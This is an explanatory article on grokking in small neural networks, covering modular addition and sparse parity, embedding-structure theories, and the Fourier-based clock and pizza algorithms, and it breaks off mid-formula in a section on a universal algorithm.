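# Representation learning and circuit formation as explanations of grokking

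## What is grokking, and what would explain it?

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears when a neural network trains for a long time on a small dataset. The network soon fits the training data, meaning that it answers nearly every training example correctly, but it keeps failing on examples it has not seen. Much later, it begins to generalise, answering the unseen examples correctly as well.

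Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the pattern in *Grokking* (2022), based on work at OpenAI. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo a number $p$ wraps around like a clock with $p$ positions, so on a 12-hour clock 11 + 2 = 1. The team trained a small network on a random half of all the division equations modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all of the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it did little or no better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

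The team discovered grokking by accident when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run that would normally have ended much earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed. The million-step figure is an extreme case, from a run in which the team raised the training budget and left out weight decay (explained below) to show how late generalisation can come. Most of their runs lasted 100,000 steps.

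### How the training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the arithmetic experiments, each input symbol enters the network as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for that symbol. The embeddings start out random, so at first the vector for 5 is no closer to the vector for 6 than to the vector for 80. Layers of hidden neurons then combine the embeddings. A typical hidden neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest score. The network's representation of its inputs is the way it encodes them as vectors, both in the embeddings and in later layers.

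Researchers split the available examples into a training set, used to adjust the weights, and a test set, used only to measure the result. (Power and colleagues call theirs a validation set.) Accuracy is the share of examples the network gets right. Loss is a smoother penalty that also depends on how confident the network is. Under the common cross-entropy loss, the loss on one example is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Training loss can therefore keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, because the network can still raise the probability it assigns to the right answers. Test loss can also rise while test accuracy stays the same. In the division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

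Gradient descent is the procedure that changes the weights. At each step it works out which small change to the weights would lower the training loss fastest, and moves them a little that way. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With $\theta$ for the list of all weights, $L$ for the training loss, $\eta$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, one step is

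$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The weight norm, $\lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$, measures the overall size of the weights. Grokking is puzzling because the update rule does not use the test set, and no new data arrive during the wait.

The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and generalising. Papers use different accuracy thresholds to measure it. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses 90% and *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) uses 95%, so delays from different papers are only roughly comparable.

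The delay also depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues varied the amount of training data on a table of permutations, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. When the training set held about 25–30% of the table, each 1% cut in the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so five such cuts would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together, as in ordinary learning. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the other changes the team tried. The network failed to generalise on some tables. On $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it never generalised within the budget, even with 95% of the table as training data.

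Grokking is one of several possible training outcomes. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe how the outcome depends on weight decay. With too little, the network keeps memorising, and with more, it groks. With still more, training and test loss fall together, and with too much, the network learns nothing.

### Two tasks

Most of the work on explaining grokking uses one of two small problems.

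Modular addition maps a pair $(a, b)$ to $a + b \bmod p$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to $p-1$. There are $p^2$ possible pairs, so researchers can test the network on every pair they left out of training. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies the case $p = 113$, which gives 12,769 pairs and means that guessing would score less than 1%. The training set contains 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800. The network fits these quickly but generalises only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

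A network can fit its training set by memorizing each answer, and Power and colleagues checked that theirs had the capacity to do so. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers taken at random from other equations. The network still reached 100% training accuracy in about the same time. No rule of arithmetic yields the scrambled answers, so the network must have memorized them individually. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has found the rule.

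Yet the rule for addition modulo $p$ is short: add the two numbers, and subtract $p$ if the total is $p$ or more. A network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot apply this rule directly, because nothing in its input shows that 6 comes after 5. It has to learn an arrangement of the symbols that makes addition easy. The arrangement researchers have found most often places the numbers around circles and adds them with sines and cosines.

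"Memorising" is a slightly imprecise word for what the network does before grokking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found that test accuracy on modular addition is above chance well before grokking. It matches the share of test pairs that can be answered by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set, so the network seems to have learned that $a+b = b+a$ and little else. They saw no such early above-chance accuracy on division, where order matters.

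Sparse parity is the other task. The input is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. The positions of those $k$ bits form a fixed set $S$ that the network has to discover. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the function as

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The answer is $+1$ when an even number of the relevant bits are $-1$, and $-1$ otherwise. Merrill and colleagues observe grokking with $n = 40$, $k = 3$ and 1,000 training examples.

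Memorising is easy here too. Their network has 1,000 hidden neurons with 40 incoming weights each, which gives it over 40,000 weights to fit 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Random strings of 40 bits are almost never identical, so the network can use the 37 irrelevant bits to tell training examples apart. Those bits don't help it classify a new string, so a network that has only memorised does no better than chance there.

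The general rule takes very little machinery. Merrill and colleagues give a construction with four hidden neurons, one of which is just a constant. If $X$ is the sum of the three relevant bits, then

$$1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(X-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(X+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-X-1)$$

equals their product. When all three bits are $+1$, for instance, $X = 3$ and the formula gives $1 + 4 - 4 - 0 = 1$.

Parity is hard to learn because identifying only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Its answer is right only when bits 3 and 4 agree, which is half the time, the same as if it had found none of the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues state the general result that, over random inputs, the parity of any wrong subset of bits has zero correlation with the answer.

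The same fact means that very few examples are enough, in principle, to identify the rule. There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 positions from 40. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after twenty examples the chance that any wrong choice remains is around one in a hundred. A training set of 1,000 examples therefore gives the network more than enough information from the start, and learning is slow because of the computation needed to find the rule.

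### What an explanation has to explain

The question "Why does grokking happen?" can mean at least three different things, so someone who asks it may get an answer to a question they didn't intend.

One question is why the network generalises at all. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, but most of them give wrong answers on other data. Something about the network or the training procedure must favour the few that generalise. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues sensibly separate this question from why generalisation is delayed, because it also arises for networks that generalise promptly, and a complete answer to it might not explain the timing.

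Another question is why generalisation comes so late. An answer has to predict how long the delay lasts, or at least how it changes with the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the initial weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that work on the internal structure of trained networks sheds light on what they end up learning but leaves this question unanswered.

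An explanation of grokking also has to account for why the change looks sudden. Some of the suddenness comes from measuring accuracy. If the right answer's score on a test example climbs steadily from 0 while a wrong answer's score stays at 10, accuracy on that example is zero until the right answer's score passes 10, then jumps to one. If many test examples cross at about the same time, the accuracy curve jumps even though nothing inside the network has changed suddenly. The logarithmic axis usually used for these curves also makes the change look more abrupt. The division run spent roughly nine tenths of its length between the first signs of generalisation and near-perfect test accuracy, but that stretch fills only the last sixth of a logarithmic axis. Researchers are therefore interested in progress measures, which are quantities they can compute during training and that change gradually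 before the visible jump.

A network can improve suddenly without a grokking delay. Barak and colleagues mostly train on a stream of fresh examples, so there is no fixed training set to memorise and therefore no delay in the sense used here. Their networks still go through a long plateau and then improve rapidly.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, also warn against reading too much into the curves. Fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar. For example, a network might already have learned the useful feature while remnants of its early fit still cause errors on the test set. Reproducing the shape of the curve is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation.

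### Two families of explanation

The explanations at the centre of the debate concern the mechanisms inside the network that compute the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation, made up of some of its components, or the features they encode, and the connections that carry information between them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use the word more loosely for any internal mechanism that leads from the input to the scores. They distinguish a memorising circuit, which fits the training examples without computing the rule, from a generalising circuit, which computes the rule and so works on unseen examples too.

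According to representation and circuit explanations, the network generalises because training has built an encoding of the inputs and a circuit that uses it to compute the rule. The delay is the time gradient descent takes to build that structure, or to strengthen it until it outweighs the memorising circuit. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues emphasise the embeddings, while Varma and colleagues emphasise the competition between circuits.

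A loss-landscape explanation treats the training or test loss as a function of all the weights, like height over a map. In this explanation, the network quickly reaches a region where the training loss is low but the test loss is high, often one where the weight norm is large. It then drifts slowly towards a region where both losses are low, and the delay is the time this drift takes. Power and colleagues similarly guessed that noise in the training steps nudges the network towards flatter parts of the landscape.

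Both explanations can be true of the same network, as a toy model in *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates. The model has two weights and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from $(w_1, w_2) = (-1, 1)$. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit that example perfectly, and gradient descent gets close to $(0, 2)$ in about ten steps. With these weights, the model gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits towards the point of smallest norm, $(1, 1)$, and a few hundred steps later the model adds correctly. The circuit explanation is that the model generalises because its weights have come to compute $x_1 + x_2$, while the landscape explanation describes the same event as movement to the low-norm end of a valley.

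In a real network, the two accounts can still imply different causes for the length of the delay. If building the representation is the slow part, a network that starts with good embeddings should generalize with almost no delay. If the slow part is the drift from large weights to small ones, keeping the weight norm small from the start should remove the delay.

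## Does generalisation begin when the embeddings become structured?

If building the representation is the slow part of grokking, test accuracy should start to rise when the embeddings take on an arrangement that suits the task. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a theory with numerical predictions. They worked it out for a toy model small enough to analyse, then looked for similar behaviour in a larger network.

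The toy model learns ordinary addition, without any wrapping around, for the numbers 0 to $p-1$. Each number $i$ has a trainable embedding $E_i$. The model adds two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small trainable network that turns the sum into an answer:

$$(a,b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(E_a + E_b).$$

The model is designed to add the two embeddings, so it gives the same output for $a+b$ and $b+a$. It still has to learn where to place the embeddings and how to decode their sums. Most experiments use $p = 10$, which gives 55 different pairs, and one-dimensional embeddings, so each number is a position on a line.

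### How structure carries an answer to a new pair

Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. Once the model has fitted the training data, its decoder outputs 14 at the point $E_6 + E_8$. If $E_5 + E_9$ is the same point, the decoder receives the same input and outputs 14 again. The model therefore gets an unseen sum right, even if its decoder is only a lookup table.

Liu and colleagues call $(i, j, m, n)$ a parallelogram when

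$$E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n,$$

up to a small tolerance, because the four embeddings then form the corners of one. Training can create parallelograms. If two training pairs have the same answer, and the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, then the model can fit both pairs only by making their sums equal.

The numbers 0 to 3 are enough to see how this works. Take the training pairs 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. The first two have the same answer, and so do the last two, so a perfect fit requires

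$$E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, \qquad E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2.$$

The first equation puts $E_1$ halfway between $E_0$ and $E_2$, and the second puts $E_2$ halfway between $E_1$ and $E_3$. The four embeddings are therefore evenly spaced along a line. Adding the equations gives $E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2$, a parallelogram that no pair of training examples imposed directly. If the training set also includes 1 + 2, the model can answer 0 + 3.

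Without 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 in the training set, only the first equation remains, and $E_3$ can take any value. If the embeddings are 0, 1, 2 and 7, for example, those of 1 and 2 sum to 3, while those of 0 and 3 sum to 7. Learning the answer to 1 + 2 therefore doesn't help the decoder answer 0 + 3.

Liu and colleagues define a representation quality index to measure how much of this structure a model has. It is the number of parallelograms among the embeddings that agree with addition, divided by the number a complete structure would have. Evenly spaced embeddings score 1, and random ones almost always score 0.

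They also used the parallelograms to predict accuracy. A pair counts as answerable if it is in the training set or forms a parallelogram with a training pair. For $p=10$ and one-dimensional embeddings, the share of answerable pairs closely matched the accuracy of the trained models. This is good evidence about why the toy model generalises, though its design makes parallelograms unusually easy to use, since the decoder receives only the sum of the embeddings. The match was looser for the six ways of reordering three objects, where the model multiplies matrices instead of adding vectors. Actual accuracy was often higher than predicted, so the model must have had some other way to generalise.

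### How long the structure takes to form

The theory replaces the real training loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings. Let $P$ be the set of all $(i,j,m,n)$ for which $i+j$ and $m+n$ are different training pairs with the same answer. The effective loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0\,|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P} \lvert E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\rvert^2, \qquad Z_0=\sum_k \lvert E_k\rvert^2 .$$

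It is zero when every parallelogram in $P$ is exact. Dividing by $Z_0$ removes the incentive to make the sums equal by shrinking all the embeddings to zero.

Liu and colleagues motivate this loss with a linear decoder, $\mathrm{Dec}(x) = Ax + b$. When two inputs need the same output, the gradient of the ordinary squared error pulls them together like a spring whose stiffness depends on $A$. If the decoder learns so slowly that $A$ hardly changes, the stiffness is roughly constant, and averaging the spring energies over $P$ gives the effective loss.

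The embeddings then move downhill:

$$\frac{dE_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{eff}}}{\partial E_i}.$$

Apart from a common rescaling of all the embeddings, this flow is linear, so its solution is a sum of fixed patterns $v_k$ that each fade at their own rate:

$$(E_0,\dots,E_{p-1})(t) = \sum_k a_k v_k e^{-\lambda_k t}.$$

The rates $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The two smallest are always zero, because shifting all the embeddings or stretching the line leaves every parallelogram intact. The third smallest, $\lambda_3$, is the rate at which the slowest departure from even spacing fades. With an embedding step size of $\eta$, the embeddings need a few times $1/(\lambda_3\eta)$ steps to line up. If $\lambda_3$ is also zero, the training data don't fully constrain the embeddings, and the line may never form.

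The four-number example shows why more data should shorten the wait. With only 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, $\lambda_3 = 0$. Adding 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 makes it positive. Adding 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 as well doubles $\lambda_3$ and so halves the predicted time, even though the new parallelogram follows from the other two and doesn't change where the process ends.

For $p=10$, the theory predicts that a random training set becomes likely to determine a unique evenly spaced line once it contains about 40% of the pairs, or 22 of the 55. In experiments, the number of steps that models needed to reach a quality index of 0.95 rose sharply as the training share fell towards the same 40%. Above that share, the theory also correctly predicts that structure forms faster with more data. Its predicted step counts match the experiments only qualitatively, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference between the effective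 loss and the real one.

This 40% is a threshold for structure, which differs slightly from test accuracy. When $p=10$, the answers 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from only one pair. If 9 + 9 is missing from the training set, no parallelogram can supply its answer, even if the embeddings form a perfect line. A random training set of 22 pairs contains all four of these pairs only about 2% of the time, so at the threshold even perfect embeddings would usually leave some test errors. Trained models also tended to form fewer parallelograms than their data allowed, so the theory describes what the data make possible better than what a particular run will achieve.

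### A race between the embeddings and the decoder

The quantity $1/\lambda_3$ gives the time the embeddings take to become structured. The grokking delay also depends on how soon the model fits the training data, which the effective theory can't predict because it leaves out the decoder. If the decoder takes as long to learn as the embeddings do, there is no delay.

Liu and colleagues studied the decoder's part by experiment. They gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates, varied these along with the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the runs into four phases:

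- **Comprehension:** the model reaches 90% accuracy on both training and validation data within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- **Grokking:** it reaches both, but validation accuracy arrives at least 1,000 steps later.
- **Memorisation:** it reaches 90% only on the training data.
- **Confusion:** it doesn't reach 90% even on the training data.

The models trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, well above the 40% threshold, so lack of data doesn't explain the failures. A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorisation, because the decoder could fit the sums wherever the embeddings happened to be. Very slow decoders with fast embeddings generalised, but took a long time because the decoder learned slowly. The best results came from embeddings that learned somewhat faster than the decoder. A decoder with a high learning rate and heavy weight decay ended in confusion. Grokking appeared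 between comprehension and memorisation, which suggests that it occurs when the decoder fits the training data before the embeddings become structured, but they still become structured later.

The derivation of the effective theory assumes a decoder that barely changes, but grokking appears when the decoder learns fast enough to fit the data before the embeddings become structured. After that, little training error is left to pull the embeddings together.

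Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, put the decoder back into the equations. They consider two embeddings that should produce the same output. Let $c$ be the distance between them and $a$ the decoder's sensitivity to that distance, with learning rates $\eta_E$ for the embeddings and $\eta_D$ for the decoder. For a linear decoder,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2\eta_D\,c^2 a, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -\eta_E\,a^2 c .$$

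The model can remove the error by bringing the embeddings together ($c \to 0$) or by making the decoder ignore the difference between them ($a \to 0$). The outcome depends on a quantity that stays constant throughout training:

$$C = \frac{a^2}{2\eta_D} - \frac{c^2}{\eta_E}.$$

If $C$ is positive, the embeddings merge, which Baek and colleagues identify with generalisation. If it is negative, the decoder fits the training data before the embeddings can merge, and they stay apart permanently, which is memorisation. In this small model, a run that has memorised never generalises. Late generalisation requires either a start close to the boundary between the two outcomes, where merging is slow, or an additional force on the embeddings, such as weight decay.

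According to the formula, the ratio of the two learning rates determines the outcome. It is unclear whether the experiments confirm this, because the paper reports a boundary at a fixed ratio in one passage and at a fixed product of the two rates in another. Another test in the paper supports the broader idea of a race. On relations such as "equal modulo 3", test accuracy was best for decoders of intermediate depth. Shallow decoders couldn't decode good embeddings, and deep ones could fit bad embeddings.

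The race account also suggests that training the embeddings faster would bring generalisation sooner. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, point out that a number's embedding receives a gradient only when that number appears in the current batch, while later weights receive one at every step. They raised the embedding learning rate to ten times that of the other weights, and the networks generalised much sooner on four arithmetic tasks, although still larger ratios made training unstable. This result fits the race account, but it also fits the other family of explanations, because a higher learning rate would shorten a drift across the loss landscape too.

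### From a line to a circle

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on addition modulo 53. Its embeddings had 256 dimensions, so the researchers plotted the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. When the network fitted only the training data, the plot showed no structure. As validation accuracy rose, the 53 numbers formed a circle, which was clear by the time the network generalised perfectly.

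Weakening the decoder also shortened the delay. Moderate weight decay on the decoder alone brought generalisation forward, as did dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. With enough dropout in the decoder, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. The race account predicts this, since a weaker decoder has more trouble fitting badly placed embeddings. But dropout changes the whole course of training as well as the decoder's capacity, so the dropout result isn't a clean test of that account.

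The parallelograms formed by an evenly spaced line don't carry over to the circle, its apparent modular counterpart. The midpoint of two points on a circle determines both points unless they are directly opposite each other, and a circle of 53 evenly spaced points has no opposite pairs. No two different pairs therefore have the same sum, so a perfect circle has a quality index of zero. No other arrangement can form the full set of parallelograms without putting every embedding in the same place. The full set requires every number to lie halfway between its neighbours all the way around the clock, so all the steps must be equal in length and direction, and 53 such steps can return to the start only if each has length zero.

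The circle can still support the right answers. When the model adds two points on it, pairs with the same answer give sums on the same line through the centre, but at different distances from the centre. A decoder that uses the line and ignores the distance can therefore do modular addition, which is one way the circle can form part of an algorithm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance is the wrong measure in such cases, and suggest judging closeness by how the decoder treats two points. They also note that the index can fail in high dimensions even for ordinary addition. One dimension may hold a perfect line while the others hold noise. The index would then be near zero even if the decoder had learned to ignore the noise.

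Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied the modular case with almost the same toy model, using addition modulo 17 and two-dimensional embeddings. The embeddings formed either circles or grids. Across 100 random starts at each of four weight-decay settings, validation accuracy tended to be lower when the grids had more flaws (correlations between −0.64 and −0.92). Networks with circles were more accurate on average than the others, but their average was still only 60–77%, so a recognisable circle isn't enough for perfect generalisation.

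The effective loss contains only attraction between sums with the same answer. Muşat added repulsion between sums with different answers, and an alignment force that draws sums with the same answer towards a common direction. A simulation of particles under these forces, with no neural network, produced the same circles and grids. Doubling the alignment force raised the number of circles from 17 to 56 out of 100, and halving it removed them all. The attraction in the original theory seems to play a part, but it can't produce the circle by itself.

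### Does the structure come first?

In the transformer, the circle and the rise in accuracy appeared at about the same time, so it is unclear which came first. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) measured the similarity between every pair of embeddings as a small network also learned addition modulo 53. Faint diagonal bands, meaning that numbers a fixed distance apart had related embeddings, appeared around epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum. The bands were clearer at epoch 450, as test accuracy began to rise, and sharp by epoch 1,200. In this network, some structure appeared before generalisation began, but most of it developed as the network generalised.

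*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) reports a different order. Hwang and Park tracked how far a network's answers violated two rules of addition, $x+y=y+x$ and $(x+y)+z=x+(y+z)$. Test accuracy became perfect once the violations fell below a rough threshold. In most cases the embeddings took on a visible geometric shape only later, as weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they occupied. On this account, the circle is largely a result of that reduction, which happens after the network has generalised.

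The later appearance of a visible shape is a real problem for the simplest version of the representation account. The evidence that symmetry comes first is weaker. A network that answers every question correctly and confidently obeys both rules automatically, so the violation score partly measures test performance. A plot of the two strongest directions can also miss structure that the network is already using. In the transformer runs of Liu and colleagues, the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively occupied grew until the network generalised, and fell only afterwards. Yet the useful structure was already there at intermediate stages, hidden by noise, because the network did better when they kept only the few directions that mattered at the end of training than when they kept the directions that were strongest at the time.

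Traces of the final circle appear even in the random starting embeddings when they are viewed along the axes from the end of training. This finding deserves less weight because, with only 53 points in 256 dimensions, a suitable choice of two axes can make random points resemble almost any picture, and training determined these axes.

The decoder may also become structured before the embeddings do. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that the output weights, the last layer of the decoder, settle into a circle first. The gradient reaches the embeddings through these weights, so once the weights lie in a plane, it can move the embeddings only within a corresponding plane, and weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. This argument explains how an organised decoder could pull the embeddings into a circle, but it assumes the plane and so doesn't explain how long the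 output weights take to settle into one. If the argument is right, the decoder helps to structure the embeddings as well as racing against them.

Interventions give firmer evidence than the order of events. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the similarity bands never appeared and the network didn't grok. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, supplied ready-made embeddings from the start. They trained a network on a quarter of the addition table modulo 113. When they encoded each number as sines and cosines, which places it on several circles at once, the network fitted the training data and generalised perfectly at the same time. Generalisation came after the usual delay when they encoded the numbers as arbitrary symbols instead.

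The experiment shows that missing structure is enough to cause the delay in this network, though supplying the right circles also gives the network a large part of the solution. The network still grokked when given embeddings from an OpenAI language model, which carry general information about numbers. Writing the numbers in binary removed the sharp delay for modular addition but not for modular multiplication, so an embedding helps only if it suits the operation being learned.

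## What computation does a network learn when it groks modular addition?

The circles in the embeddings give every number a position, but a network still has to combine two positions into an answer. Nanda and colleagues worked out how one network does this by analysing its weights after it had grokked addition modulo 113. The network is a one-layer transformer. Its embeddings feed into attention, which mixes information from the two inputs, then into 512 hidden neurons, and finally into output weights that score each of the 113 possible answers. They call the computation Fourier multiplication because it turns numbers into sine and cosine waves and multiplies them together.

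### From angles to an answer

The network uses a few whole-number frequencies. Each frequency $k$ defines a circle on which the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. For each frequency, the computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention layer and the hidden neurons add the two angles, using the identities

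$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$x\cos(w_kc) + y\sin(w_kc) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the cosine and sine from step 2.

The score for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then a multiple of $p$ and the angle is a whole number of turns. The network doesn't need to subtract $p$, because angles wrap around.

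Step 3 needs only weighted sums, because $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$ are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Attention can do this because each head averages the two inputs' vectors using weights that depend on the inputs. In this network, the weight on $a$ is close to $0.5 + \alpha(\cos w_ka - \cos w_kb)$, up to a shift in the angles. The head multiplies that weight by vectors that also contain sines and cosines, which gives some of the products in step 2. Two of the four heads work this way, and the other two mainly make the waves larger. The hidden neurons compute the remaining products.

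### Why the network uses several frequencies

A small case shows what each extra frequency contributes. Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at about 154° and 5 at about 257°. The angles add up to 411°, or 51° after a full turn, which is where 1 sits. With equal weights on the frequencies, the scores are:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
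|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the correct answer, 1, the highest score, but the nearest wrong answers, 0 and 2, score only 0.38 lower. Adding a second frequency widens this gap to 1.60 because 0 and 2 are farther from 1 on the second circle than on the first. Frequencies 4 to 6 give the same cosines as 1 to 3, so only three frequencies are distinct. With all three, every wrong answer scores 3.5 below the correct one.

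The gap matters much more when $p$ is large. With $p = 113$ and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest rival 0.998. To reach the test loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ that Nanda and colleagues measured, a network would have to multiply its single cosine by about 10,000, which would take very large weights. Their network uses five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best rival 2.6, so multiplying by about 7 is enough.

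### How good is the evidence?

The embeddings of this network contain waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers substantially use only five of them. A formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden neurons. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

A good fit alone doesn't show that the network relies on these waves, so the team also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the remainder was noise, but the loss was already tiny and the network already answered correctly. Stronger evidence came from removing the ten directions that carry the key frequencies from the neurons to the output. This raised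 the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Four more runs of the same set-up, with different random starting weights, also ended in Fourier multiplication. They used three or four key frequencies each, and mostly different ones: one run settled on 2, 9, 19 and 31, another on 40, 44 and 53. The algorithm was therefore the same in all five runs, while the choice of frequencies depended on the random start. (When the circuit forms during training, and why training finds it at all, are separate questions with their own evidence.)

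### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gives both inputs the same weight. The second network's hidden neurons receive only the average of the two embeddings, with no products from the attention layer. It still learned to add perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles.

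Zhong and colleagues call the usual Fourier multiplication the clock algorithm, because it adds angles the way a clock hand does. They call the other method the pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

Like the sums of two points on a circle, midpoints with the same answer share a line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. The midpoint's direction gives half the angle the network needs, and it may point the wrong way along the line, because the first factor can be negative. Absolute values solve both problems. They remove the sign, and the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ doubles the angle. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$.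 The resulting score for $c$ is about

$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\;\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

That factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. If $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and almost all information about its direction is lost. Errors should therefore depend on the distance between the inputs, and experiments on the equal-attention network showed this pattern. Keeping only one circle of its embeddings reduced accuracy to 33%, with no correct answers at certain values of $a-b$. Keeping three circles restored accuracy to above 90%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about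 75%.

The team then trained many transformers with attention set at different points between fixed and fully learned. The learned method changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as this setting increased. Wider networks needed a higher setting to learn the clock method, presumably because extra hidden neurons make the pizza method easier. Some networks seemed to use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others.

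Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy passed the team's test for circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. The test is strict because it requires each of the four strongest directions in the embeddings to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixes two frequencies in one direction would fail. The figures show that neat circles are less typical than the best-known examples suggest, but not that most networks avoid Fourier features.

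### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

A later group of researchers disputes the distinction. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined the input that each first-layer neuron receives before it applies ReLU. Across many architectures and settings, this input was close to a sum of two waves,

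$$\cos(w_ka + \phi) + \cos(w_kb + \psi),$$

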